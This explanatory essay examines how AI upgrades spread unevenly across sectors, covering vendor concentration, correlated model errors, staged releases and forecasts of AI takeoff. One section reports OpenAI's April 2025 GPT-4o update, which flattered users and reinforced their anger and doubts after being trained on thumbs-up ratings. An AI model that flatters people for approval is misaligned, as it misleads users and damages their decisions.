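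Unlike most AI tools, cash machines also became more useful to a bank's customers as the bank installed more of them. A bank with 50 branches could offer 50 places to withdraw money. *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects* found that, as expected, banks with more branches adopted earlier. An AI assistant that drafts loan documents in one branch doesn't become more useful when another branch gets it, although the bank does save money by setting it up only once.

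Credit scoring for small business loans is closer to AI, since it replaces part of a loan officer's judgement with a statistical model. Akhavein and colleagues studied 95 large US banking organisations and found that more than half had adopted it by June 1997. Larger organisations adopted earlier, as did those in the New York area. Concentration in their local markets didn't help explain which organisations adopted first.

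### Large firms and concentrated markets are different things

Large firms use more AI in any market. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 49.9% of the largest 1% of US employers on its site mentioned AI in job ads in 2025, compared with 1.3% of the smallest third. Comparisons between industries that don't account for firm size may mistake its effect for an effect of concentration.

A market can easily be concentrated even though its firms are small, or unconcentrated even though they are large. Four village garages with equal shares of local repairs have a concentration index of 2,500, although each may employ only five people. A hundred equal manufacturers selling across Europe have an index of 100, even if each employs 5,000. In the data used by Akhavein and colleagues, larger banking organisations tended to operate in less concentrated markets, because they were in big cities with many competitors.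 Ignoring size would therefore make concentration look worse for adoption than it is in banking, and better than it is in an industry where a few very large firms serve the whole country.

### European industries and their suppliers

A firm's use of AI may also depend on competition among its suppliers. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries, using four rounds of a European business survey between 2021 and 2025. They calculated how much each industry relies on energy, transport, communications, professional services and retail, and how far national rules restrict competition in those sectors.

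An industry that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure of restrictions on suppliers had an index of AI use about 0.10 standard deviations lower. The share of its firms using at least three types of AI was about 0.08 standard deviations lower, although this result was only weakly significant. The share using no AI hardly changed. Restrictions on suppliers thus seem to be linked more to firms using fewer types of AI than to fewer firms using AI at all. The researchers suggest that such rules raise the cost of energy and communications, and that sheltered business services put less pressure on their customers to modernise.

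The effect on the index was roughly half that of organisational capital, which mostly reflects investment in managers' skills. In 2025 alone, the effect was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was almost the same size and was based on a quarter as many observations, so the result doesn't show that the link has disappeared.

Average firm size had no significant effect once Cette and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between countries and between industries. But if carmakers are large and restaurants small in every country, those controls absorb most of the effect of size.

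These findings are about rules that limit competition, not concentration itself. An industry without such rules can still have only three suppliers, as is the case for those serving US hospitals and small banks.

### Hospitals and their records vendors

Epic supplied electronic records to about 42% of US acute-care hospitals in 2024, Oracle Health to 23% and Meditech to 15%. Those three shares alone give a concentration index above 2,500. Hospitals are much less concentrated nationally, but many get AI from the same company. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from their records vendor.

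A vendor can bring a new model into hospitals quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by April Epic and Microsoft were working with several hospital systems to have it draft replies to patients' messages. The drafts appeared inside software that doctors already used, so hospitals didn't have to build a connection to the records. But when UC San Diego Health tested the drafts, doctors spent about a fifth longer reading messages and replied no faster.

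A vendor can speed up an upgrade or hold it back, depending on how soon it acts and whether hospitals can connect the new model without it. In a hypothetical case, a teaching hospital would need 5 months to connect the model to its records on its own, a city hospital 14 months, and a rural hospital 40. Once the vendor releases its own version, they would need 2, 3 and 6 months, respectively, to start using it.

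| Hypothetical case | Teaching | City | Rural | Average lag | Spread of lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vendor version | 5 | 14 | 40 | 19.7 | 35 |
| Vendor takes 9 months, other tools allowed | 5 | 12 | 15 | 10.7 | 10 |
| Vendor takes 9 months, no other tools | 11 | 12 | 15 | 12.7 | 4 |
| Vendor takes 24 months, other tools allowed | 5 | 14 | 30 | 16.3 | 25 |
| Vendor takes 24 months, no other tools | 26 | 27 | 30 | 27.7 | 4 |

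*All figures are in months and invented for illustration.*

The rural hospital gains from the vendor in every case, because it would take so long on its own. The teaching hospital never gains, and it loses 21 months if it has to wait for a slow vendor. If the hospitals can't use other tools, all three adopt within four months of each other whether the vendor is fast or slow, so close adoption dates don't show that a vendor is serving its customers well.

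Hospitals may also wait by choice, since a dominant vendor can delay the purchase of a rival's tool simply by promising its own version. In August 2025 Epic announced an AI tool for writing up appointments, although specialist companies already sold similar tools to its customers. Hospitals had good reason to wait for Epic's version, which would probably be easier to connect and might cost less. Hoppe describes a model in which news of a coming improvement likewise leads firms to put off adopting what is already available.

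### Small banks and their core systems

A bank's core system records its accounts, deposits and loans. Roughly 70% of US banks get theirs from Fiserv, FIS or Jack Henry. A community bank with 40 employees may have no programmers, so it depends on one of these companies to connect an AI assistant to customers' accounts. When that company builds the connection, hundreds of banks that could not have built it themselves can get it at once.

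Long contracts weaken a vendor's incentive to add AI tools quickly. If contracts last seven years and expire evenly over time, only about one bank in seven can leave without a penalty in any year. If a rival offered a useful AI tool two years earlier, about 29% of the slower vendor's customers could switch without a penalty before their own vendor caught up. The rest would have to wait or pay to leave. The slower vendor still has some reason to add the tool, because it can charge for it.

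Banks that share a vendor may still get an upgrade at different times, because the vendor may run several systems. Fiserv has run more than a dozen core banking systems, many of them from companies it bought. If its engineers connect a model to four of these systems one at a time, and each takes three months, banks on the last system wait nine months longer than banks on the first.

Instant payments illustrate how slowly technology can spread through software vendors. The Federal Reserve launched its FedNow service in July 2023 with 35 banks and credit unions ready to use it, out of roughly 9,000 in the country. Most small institutions connect through a vendor, but fraud or weak demand may also have held them back.

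A vendor's schedule matters only for AI tools that need the core system, such as an assistant that checks a customer's balance and changes a payment date.

### WhatsApp and Android

Messaging apps and phone operating systems also influence which assistants people use. Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT inside WhatsApp, and OpenAI said more than 50 million had done so. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, then barred general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to send messages, but kept its own Meta AI in the app. Businesses could still use AI to serve their own customers, so an airline's booking assistant could stay.

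Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025, and the European Commission opened an investigation the same month. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to impose interim measures. Meta said in March it would admit rival assistants in Europe for 12 months, for a fee.

For most people the ban probably caused little delay, since they could install the ChatGPT app instead. The ban matters more to a market trader who runs a business through WhatsApp and rarely opens anything else. A fee for each message would let rivals back in, but it would hurt free assistants most, since they may earn nothing from the conversation.

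Control of the operating system could matter more. A chatbot can answer questions from its own app, but an agent that reads the screen and books a taxi in another app needs permissions that the operating system controls. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. Without such access, an upgrade that makes another company's agent better at operating apps may do little for Android users until Google matches it.

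### Does AI change concentration?

Adoption can also change concentration. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that banks had used cash machines with some success to attract customers from competitors. Local markets became more concentrated when large banks installed the machines, and tended to become less concentrated when small banks did.

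AI could either raise or lower market concentration. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an incomplete draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares US industries by growth in the share of job advertisements listing AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, in industries where this growth was one standard deviation higher, the leading firm's share of sales rose by 8 percentage points more and the concentration index by about 30% more. From 2019 to 2025, the differences were 0.1 percentage points and 0.6%, neither distinguishable from zero.

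The later estimates are precise enough to make another 30% effect very unlikely. But a standard deviation may not represent the same amount of AI hiring in both periods, and the sales figures cover only publicly listed companies. Job advertisements also miss firms that simply buy an AI subscription.

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first. In a simplified example, one firm sells $50 million a year, five others sell $10 million each, and AI raises an adopter's sales by 20%. If only the large firm adopts, its market share rises from 50% to 54.5%, and the concentration index rises from 3,000 to about 3,390. Once the other five adopt, the index returns to 3,000.

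In the full model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. US adoption has already passed that level in the Census survey, so concentration should now be falling as AI spreads. But the turning point depends on assumptions about how much firms differ and how much adoption costs. The model also compares settled economies, so it doesn't show how long the fall would take. Lower concentration doesn't guarantee lower prices either. When cheaper AI drives adoption in the model, average markups (the gap between prices and costs) keep rising. In the data, markups rose with AI hiring in both periods.

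Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect more capable AI to favour large firms. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't know what people on the spot know. For example, a café manager knows which cakes sell on a rainy Tuesday, but head office doesn't. If AI can record such knowledge and head office can process all of it, central control becomes more attractive.

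In their model, a company has N local units, and head office can process information from K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, while α is the share of that value a manager could achieve alone. Central ownership is certain to be better when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés with α at 0.2, if head office can process information from only five, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as valuable before the condition holds. If AI lets head office process information from all ten, coordination has to make effort only 1.24 times as valuable. Chains could then grow at the expense of independent cafés.

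Most of the evidence for this view predates modern AI. By the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough and which varieties it should bake. The four largest US firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but information technology was only one possible cause. In an undergraduate thesis, *Analyzing How the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Affects Industry Concentration*, Tan (2024) found that AI adoption raised the sales shares of leading US firms between 2009 and 2019. That result fits the earlier period in the San Francisco data but doesn't cover the years after 2019.

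Small firms may also benefit in ways that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's main case doesn't capture. They acknowledge that if head office's knowledge becomes easy to copy, local managers could use it too. An independent café with a good AI assistant might forecast demand as well as a chain does.

A simple correlation between concentration and AI use is hard to interpret because causation can run both ways. In the example with six firms, an industry where only the largest firm had adopted AI would be more concentrated than an identical industry without AI, even though concentration had no effect on adoption. If the other five firms then adopted it, the industry would use much more AI but be no more concentrated than it was before any firm adopted. A researcher could find a strong correlation one year and none a few years later, even if the effect of concentration on adoption hadn't changed.

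Mergers between national companies could provide a better test. When two hospital chains merge, concentration rises in towns where both had hospitals but not in towns where only one did. The merged chain is larger everywhere, so studying its behaviour can't separate the effect of size from that of concentration. Its independent local rivals haven't changed size, so if those in the newly concentrated towns adopt AI earlier or later than similar hospitals elsewhere, the difference is more likely to come from concentration.

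## What can go wrong when many domains upgrade together?

When a records vendor moves hundreds of hospitals to a new model in the same month, they all get its faults along with its improvements. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI system to read scans, and each system misreads 5% of them. If the errors are independent, all ten systems misread the same scan about once in ten trillion cases (0.05¹⁰). If the hospitals run ten copies of one system, all ten misread the same 5% of scans.

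A second opinion is much less useful when hospitals all use copies of one AI system, because a patient whose scan one hospital misreads will get the same wrong answer at the others. If the hospitals used different systems, each with the same 5% error rate but independent errors, the patient would have a 95% chance of a correct reading at another hospital.

Real systems lie somewhere in between, and even a small overlap in their errors makes it much more likely that they all fail at once. Suppose all ten systems misread the same 1% of scans, perhaps because those scans show a rare condition missing from everyone's training data, and each system also errs independently on about 4% of the rest. Each still misreads about 5% of scans overall, but all ten now misread the same scan once in a hundred cases, about 100 billion times as often as if their errors were fully independent.

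When sectors upgrade at the same time, they also lose the early warning that one sector's faults can give the others. Suppose software firms start using an upgrade after 2 months, law firms after 9 and builders after 31, and users take 4 months to discover a serious fault. Law firms and builders can then wait for a corrected version. If all three sectors start in the same month, they all work with the fault for 4 months. Staggered upgrades can therefore protect later sectors, at least from faults that show up in the kind of work the early sectors do.

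### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies protects a sector only if those models fail on different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a separate comparison of 349 models, where most questions had more options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

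In the 71-model comparison, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models had the same developer, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Better models, even those from different companies, thus seem to be converging on the same mistakes. A 2025 study by Goel and others, which Kim and colleagues summarise, also found that more capable models make more similar errors.

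Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The measure also doesn't count how often two models get the same question wrong.

Two AI products can be nearly identical without the customer knowing. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A firm that bought both as a precaution against errors would have gained almost nothing.

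The researchers also simulated firms that used language models to screen real CVs, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got no interview. With one shared model, the figure would be 75%, because every firm would choose the same quarter. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable for the job.

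### How a better tool can give worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse decisions collectively when they all adopt a more accurate algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An algorithm does slightly better, with 55%, 26% and 19%.

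| Who ranks the applicants | Chance for a firm using its recruiter | Chance for a firm using the algorithm | Chance that either firm hires the outstanding applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 41.3% | | 82.5% |
| One recruiter, one algorithm | 39.6% | 44.5% | 84.1% |
| Both use the algorithm | | 40.5% | 81.0% |

*All figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.*

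Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each is less likely to hire well than when both relied on recruiters, because an applicant the algorithm ranks last at one firm is also ranked last at the other.

The loss here is only 1.5 percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a mathematical limit on such losses in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to threaten overall welfare much there. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. Applicants who received offers did better with a single model because they had more offers to choose from.

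For hiring, the evidence favours upgrading to better models but keeping several suppliers. Shared errors are more dangerous in sectors such as banking, where one firm's failure can cause others to fail, than in hiring, where one firm's bad choice rarely stops another from operating.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions, and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. They used it for everything from work to personal advice.

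OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for its models had a section against such behaviour. The small trial missed the problem because it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery tends to please them.

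The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### The switch to GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. TechRound lists eight, including GPT-4o and o3. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) found that many users were unhappy to lose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April, and *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) reported roughly 800 million in December, so the August figure was somewhere between the two.

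GPT-5 relied on a router to send each question to either a quick model or a more thorough one. The router broke for part of a day soon after the launch, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Information Age (2025). Users couldn't go back to an older model while OpenAI fixed the router, because the company had just removed those models.

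Altman soon promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that the model was back within a week of the launch. Many of the complaints were about taste rather than errors. OpenAI had written in April that "a single default can't capture every preference".

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

An ordinary software update did far more visible damage in 2024. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. That was under 1% of the total, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption.

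CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update whose rules could refer to 21 pieces of data, when the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never read it. A new rule required the program to check that position, and it tried to read data that didn't exist. CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault because they had also accepted anything there.

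CrowdStrike released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the small, frequent updates that helped the software recognise new threats, so a hospital that kept an older version could still have had its computers crash. AI customers face a similar risk if they stay on one version of a model but the supplier can still change the safety filter or search tool used with it.

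CrowdStrike's faulty update was live for only 78 minutes, but getting about 99% of the company's Windows installations back online took until around 29 July. A computer that keeps crashing can't easily download a fix, so staff had to repair many by hand.

### What financial authorities have warned about

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that an outage at an AI provider could spread disruption within minutes, while shared errors could build up slowly and become apparent only when someone compares several firms. The members come mainly from banks and technology companies, and their views are not the Bank's policy.

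Comparing results across institutions can reveal an error that each would miss on its own. Suppose 20 banks each make 1,000 loans and expect 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 7. If an error in a model they share raises the number to 57, each bank will probably attribute the increase to chance. But the 20 banks together have 1,140 defaults instead of the expected 1,000, a difference of about 4.5 standard deviations, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

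The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, is worried about dependence on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warns that banks might struggle to replace them. But it found that financial firms apparently made little use of generative AI for critical operations, so the immediate danger was probably modest. Only a few of the FSB members surveyed were assessing how critical AI services had become to firms, which makes it hard to know when firms start relying on generative AI for critical operations.

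Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, warn that a small number of providers can create single points of failure, and that similar models could lead investors to hold the same assets and sell them at the same time. They rank both risks below the difficulty of monitoring AI at all.

In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) also warned that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk (*Financial Stability Review*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), ECB researchers found that firms could share a risk even when they used AI for different tasks. If one bank uses a model to detect fraud and another uses the same model to score loans, an outage stops both.

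### One supplier can also fix everything at once

OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o for everyone. Suppose instead that 1,000 firms each run their own copy of a faulty model and have a 5% chance of installing the correction in any week. About half would still have the fault after 13 weeks, and about 70 would after a year.

Fixes also take longer to prepare when there are many versions. CrowdStrike had to add its permanent fix to every Windows version of its software since February 2024, and planned to make it generally available by 9 August, three weeks after the crash.

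Fixing security flaws slowly is becoming more dangerous because AI can find them quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that firms will have to fix flaws faster and more often, which could cause disruption if they manage the changes badly. An update that fixes a known security flaw should therefore have a shorter trial than one that only makes a model more capable.

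### What the safeguards cost in speed

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to a few users first | Days, for nearly everyone | Crashes and other obvious faults | Faults that users like or notice late |
| Pinned versions | As long as each customer chooses | Unexpected changes | Old faults |
| Second supplier | Extra setup and testing | Outages and withdrawn models | Errors that both models make |
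| Sector-specific tests | Months to build, days to rerun | Faults in one kind of work | Rare faults |

*The times are rough illustrations.*

Staged release is usually the safeguard that causes the least delay. Suppose a supplier upgrades 1% of customers immediately, another 9% after three days and the rest after seven days. The average customer waits 6.6 days, and a fault found within the first three days reaches only 1% of customers. A week is short compared with lags that last many months, and if customers are chosen at random for each stage, every sector waits about equally long. CrowdStrike adopted a similar system after its outage, with a waiting period after each stage.

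A random sample can miss a small sector, however. If a supplier's customers include 50 dialysis clinics, a 1% sample has about a 61% chance of including none of them. The supplier could avoid this by choosing a few customers from every sector. But no reasonable waiting period would be long enough to catch an error in loan decisions that shows up only when borrowers default a year later.

Pinning a model version lets each customer decide when to upgrade without slowing anyone else down. During the switch to GPT-5, firms whose software requested GPT-4o through the API could keep using it. But cautious sectors will tend to wait longest, which widens the gap between the fastest and slowest sectors to upgrade.

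A second supplier helps most when the main one has an outage or withdraws a model, and is less useful as a check on accuracy. If a hospital asked two models every question and sent a case to a doctor only when they disagreed, it would miss about 60% of the cases in which both were wrong, at the rate Kim and colleagues found among 71 models. Both suppliers may also depend on the same cloud company. Common interfaces make a second model easier to connect, but the FSB warns that too many providers can make a firm's systems hard to manage. A bank could instead keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a backup.

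Tests designed for one sector can catch faults that a general trial would miss. A law firm could keep 200 old contracts with known problems and run every new model on them before switching. The firm would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure if the new model mishandled 2% of such contracts, but only an 18% chance if it mishandled 0.1%. Members of the Bank of England's consortium recommend testing the whole system as well as its parts, since suppliers may update one model without changing the others.

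The delay depends mostly on whether a sector has its tests ready. A software company with thousands of automatic checks might be delayed by an afternoon, while a building contractor might spend months collecting examples before it could test anything. A trade association could build one set of tests for all its members. This would help small firms most and keep the safeguard from widening the gap between sectors.

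## Would a far more capable AI reach every domain at once?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI system could suddenly become far more capable than all the others. Shared standards were central to their disagreement. If many developers improve their systems together, a hospital or a building firm can buy a better one from any of them, but if one system improves alone, whoever controls it decides which domains gain and when.

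### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson (2008) discussed the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could use its own tools to get ahead of everyone else, this one should have had a good chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

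He then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small when firms need inputs from each other and when information leaks. Shared standards make leaks more useful, because a firm can copy a rival's idea more easily if their products have similar designs. Yudkowsky accepted the list but put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't.

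Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs could trade what they had learned. Researchers in 2008 were building AI in many incompatible ways, and nobody could buy ready-made knowledge to add to a new system. Even two AIs with the same design might each form their own concept of an apple, and neither could easily read the other's. So an AI's improvements to itself would mostly not spread to other AIs.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out varied and then converge. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, many small features that developers can add or swap. If AIs improved mainly by accumulating content, and developers shared standards for exchanging it, the whole industry could grow very quickly without one project racing ahead. A single project would need a long series of powerful insights into architecture to pull far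 ahead. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times (2²⁰), and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

The lead also depends on how fast rivals copy. If a project has one of these insights each month, and its rivals have none of their own but copy each one after two months, the project never leads by more than two insights, a factor of four. If it has one every week and copying still takes eight weeks, its lead grows to eight insights, a factor of 256 (2⁸). Leaks and standards keep developers close together only if copying is fast compared with progress.

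Yudkowsky pointed out that even if Hanson is right that AIs won't race ahead of each other, AIs as a group could still race ahead of people. Similarly, four AI developers could stay level with one another while the software industry pulled far ahead of construction and nursing.

### How their predictions turned out

"FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in an AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate began, gives Hanson the better record overall. Most developers have settled on neural networks, mainly transformers. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text. Researchers reuse parts of one trained network in another, and can merge two image generators with a common origin by averaging their weights.

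Computing power has also mattered more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Nearly all the major advances since 2012 have relied on much more computing power. That makes it harder for a small project to improve suddenly without anyone noticing, because it would first have to acquire a great many chips.

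Hanson's worst prediction was that serious AI projects would import knowledge from Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand. He thought Cyc was promising, while Yudkowsky considered most of it bogus. Today's leading systems don't need it.

The review probably gives Hanson too much credit on trade in learned content. AI companies rarely buy a block of legal or chemical knowledge from a competitor and insert it into their own model. Each mostly trains its own model on large collections of text, many of them similar. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction that developers would start from standard examples and redo the learning themselves. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, but language models have made that idea look much more plausible.

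But Hanson was right that an AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a study that compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial examples.

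Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made much of the possibility that one trained model would cover most domains. Such a model holds what it has learned about law and programming in the same network, so nobody has to trade that knowledge between separate systems. Companies do share methods and interfaces such as MCP. The result so far is closer to what Hanson expected, with about four companies at the frontier and others perhaps six months behind. But if progress became much faster, a six-month lead would mean a far larger gap in capability than it does now.

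### Many services or one system?

In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler imagined advanced AI as a large collection of separate services. One service might translate, another might interpret what a customer wants, and others would test and upgrade the rest. The ability to do a task well would be separate from the ability to learn it. AI could then help improve AI very quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Hanson discusses the proposal in *How Lumpy AI Services?*

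Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quotes, expected services to come before a unified agent because they need less computing power. But he thought a unified agent would eventually do better at most tasks, because in deep learning, systems trained as a whole had repeatedly beaten those assembled from designed parts. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that services needing similar abilities would be more efficient to merge.

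Hanson's answer came from the economics of firms. A company tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination and is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, buying from a specialist is usually more efficient, which is one reason most scholars don't expect a few giant firms to absorb the whole economy. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were too quick to assume that AI would be an exception.

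The critics have been right about the models. GPT-6.2 Astra can write software, work on legal assignments and control a simulated robot without a separate network for each. Drexler's picture better fits the products around the models, because different companies supply the records system, the search tool and the security checks. A unified model can therefore improve in many domains on the same day, but the slowest service each domain depends on still delays progress there.

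### Forecasts from late 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor took the same position in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

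Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They think analysis should begin by finding a bottleneck and then work out how to widen it.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will remove the bottlenecks itself, mainly because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI. A model that improves its own design would still need permission to prescribe a drug or read a company's accounts.

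The opposing view is that adoption can accelerate itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, trace a formal version of this argument to the researcher Tom Davidson. In that version, once AI automates part of the world's mental work, the extra labour can help automate the rest, including the work of deploying AI. Others add that a sufficiently capable system could adapt to each organisation and learn on the job, as a good new employee does.

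Davidson's own summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes how quickly AI's abilities grow from how quickly its effects on a particular domain grow, and says that deployment decisions and bottlenecks influence the effects much more. Davidson measures the growth in ability by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. On one assumption about how much computing this needs, he gives about a 40% chance that it takes less than a year and a 70% chance that it takes less than three. These odds are only about ability, so they give little indication of when a builder would benefit.

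AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, goes further. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will make today's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, the group lists nanofactories among the possibilities for the next decade.

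In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel bases this on mathematics, where AI has quickly solved problems with checkable answers. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models, so working through a long list of well-defined problems is more useful to them than to mathematicians.

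Another critic, Cindy Wu, says the hard part is defining a measure of general ability that a model can't cheat. Patel suggests several, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argues that gains in AI research spread widely, citing the transformer, which researchers invented for translation and which then worked for images and much else.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the *AI 2027* team, puts it above 50%. They differ mainly on whether AI could keep improving itself for a long time with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

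Some economists also expect fast progress in AI to affect the economy slowly. Moll and Imas (2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. An economy growing at 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with less than three years at the 30% that some AI insiders have forecast.

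| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Moll and Imas | Growth above 10% a year within 10–15 years | Extremely unlikely |

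These dates differ partly because each person is forecasting something different. Patel's 2030 is about ability, while full automation also requires people to use that ability. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, and the survey predates most of the progress that changed Patel's mind, but many experts evidently expect use to trail far behind ability.

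### Faster progress can leave slow sectors further behind

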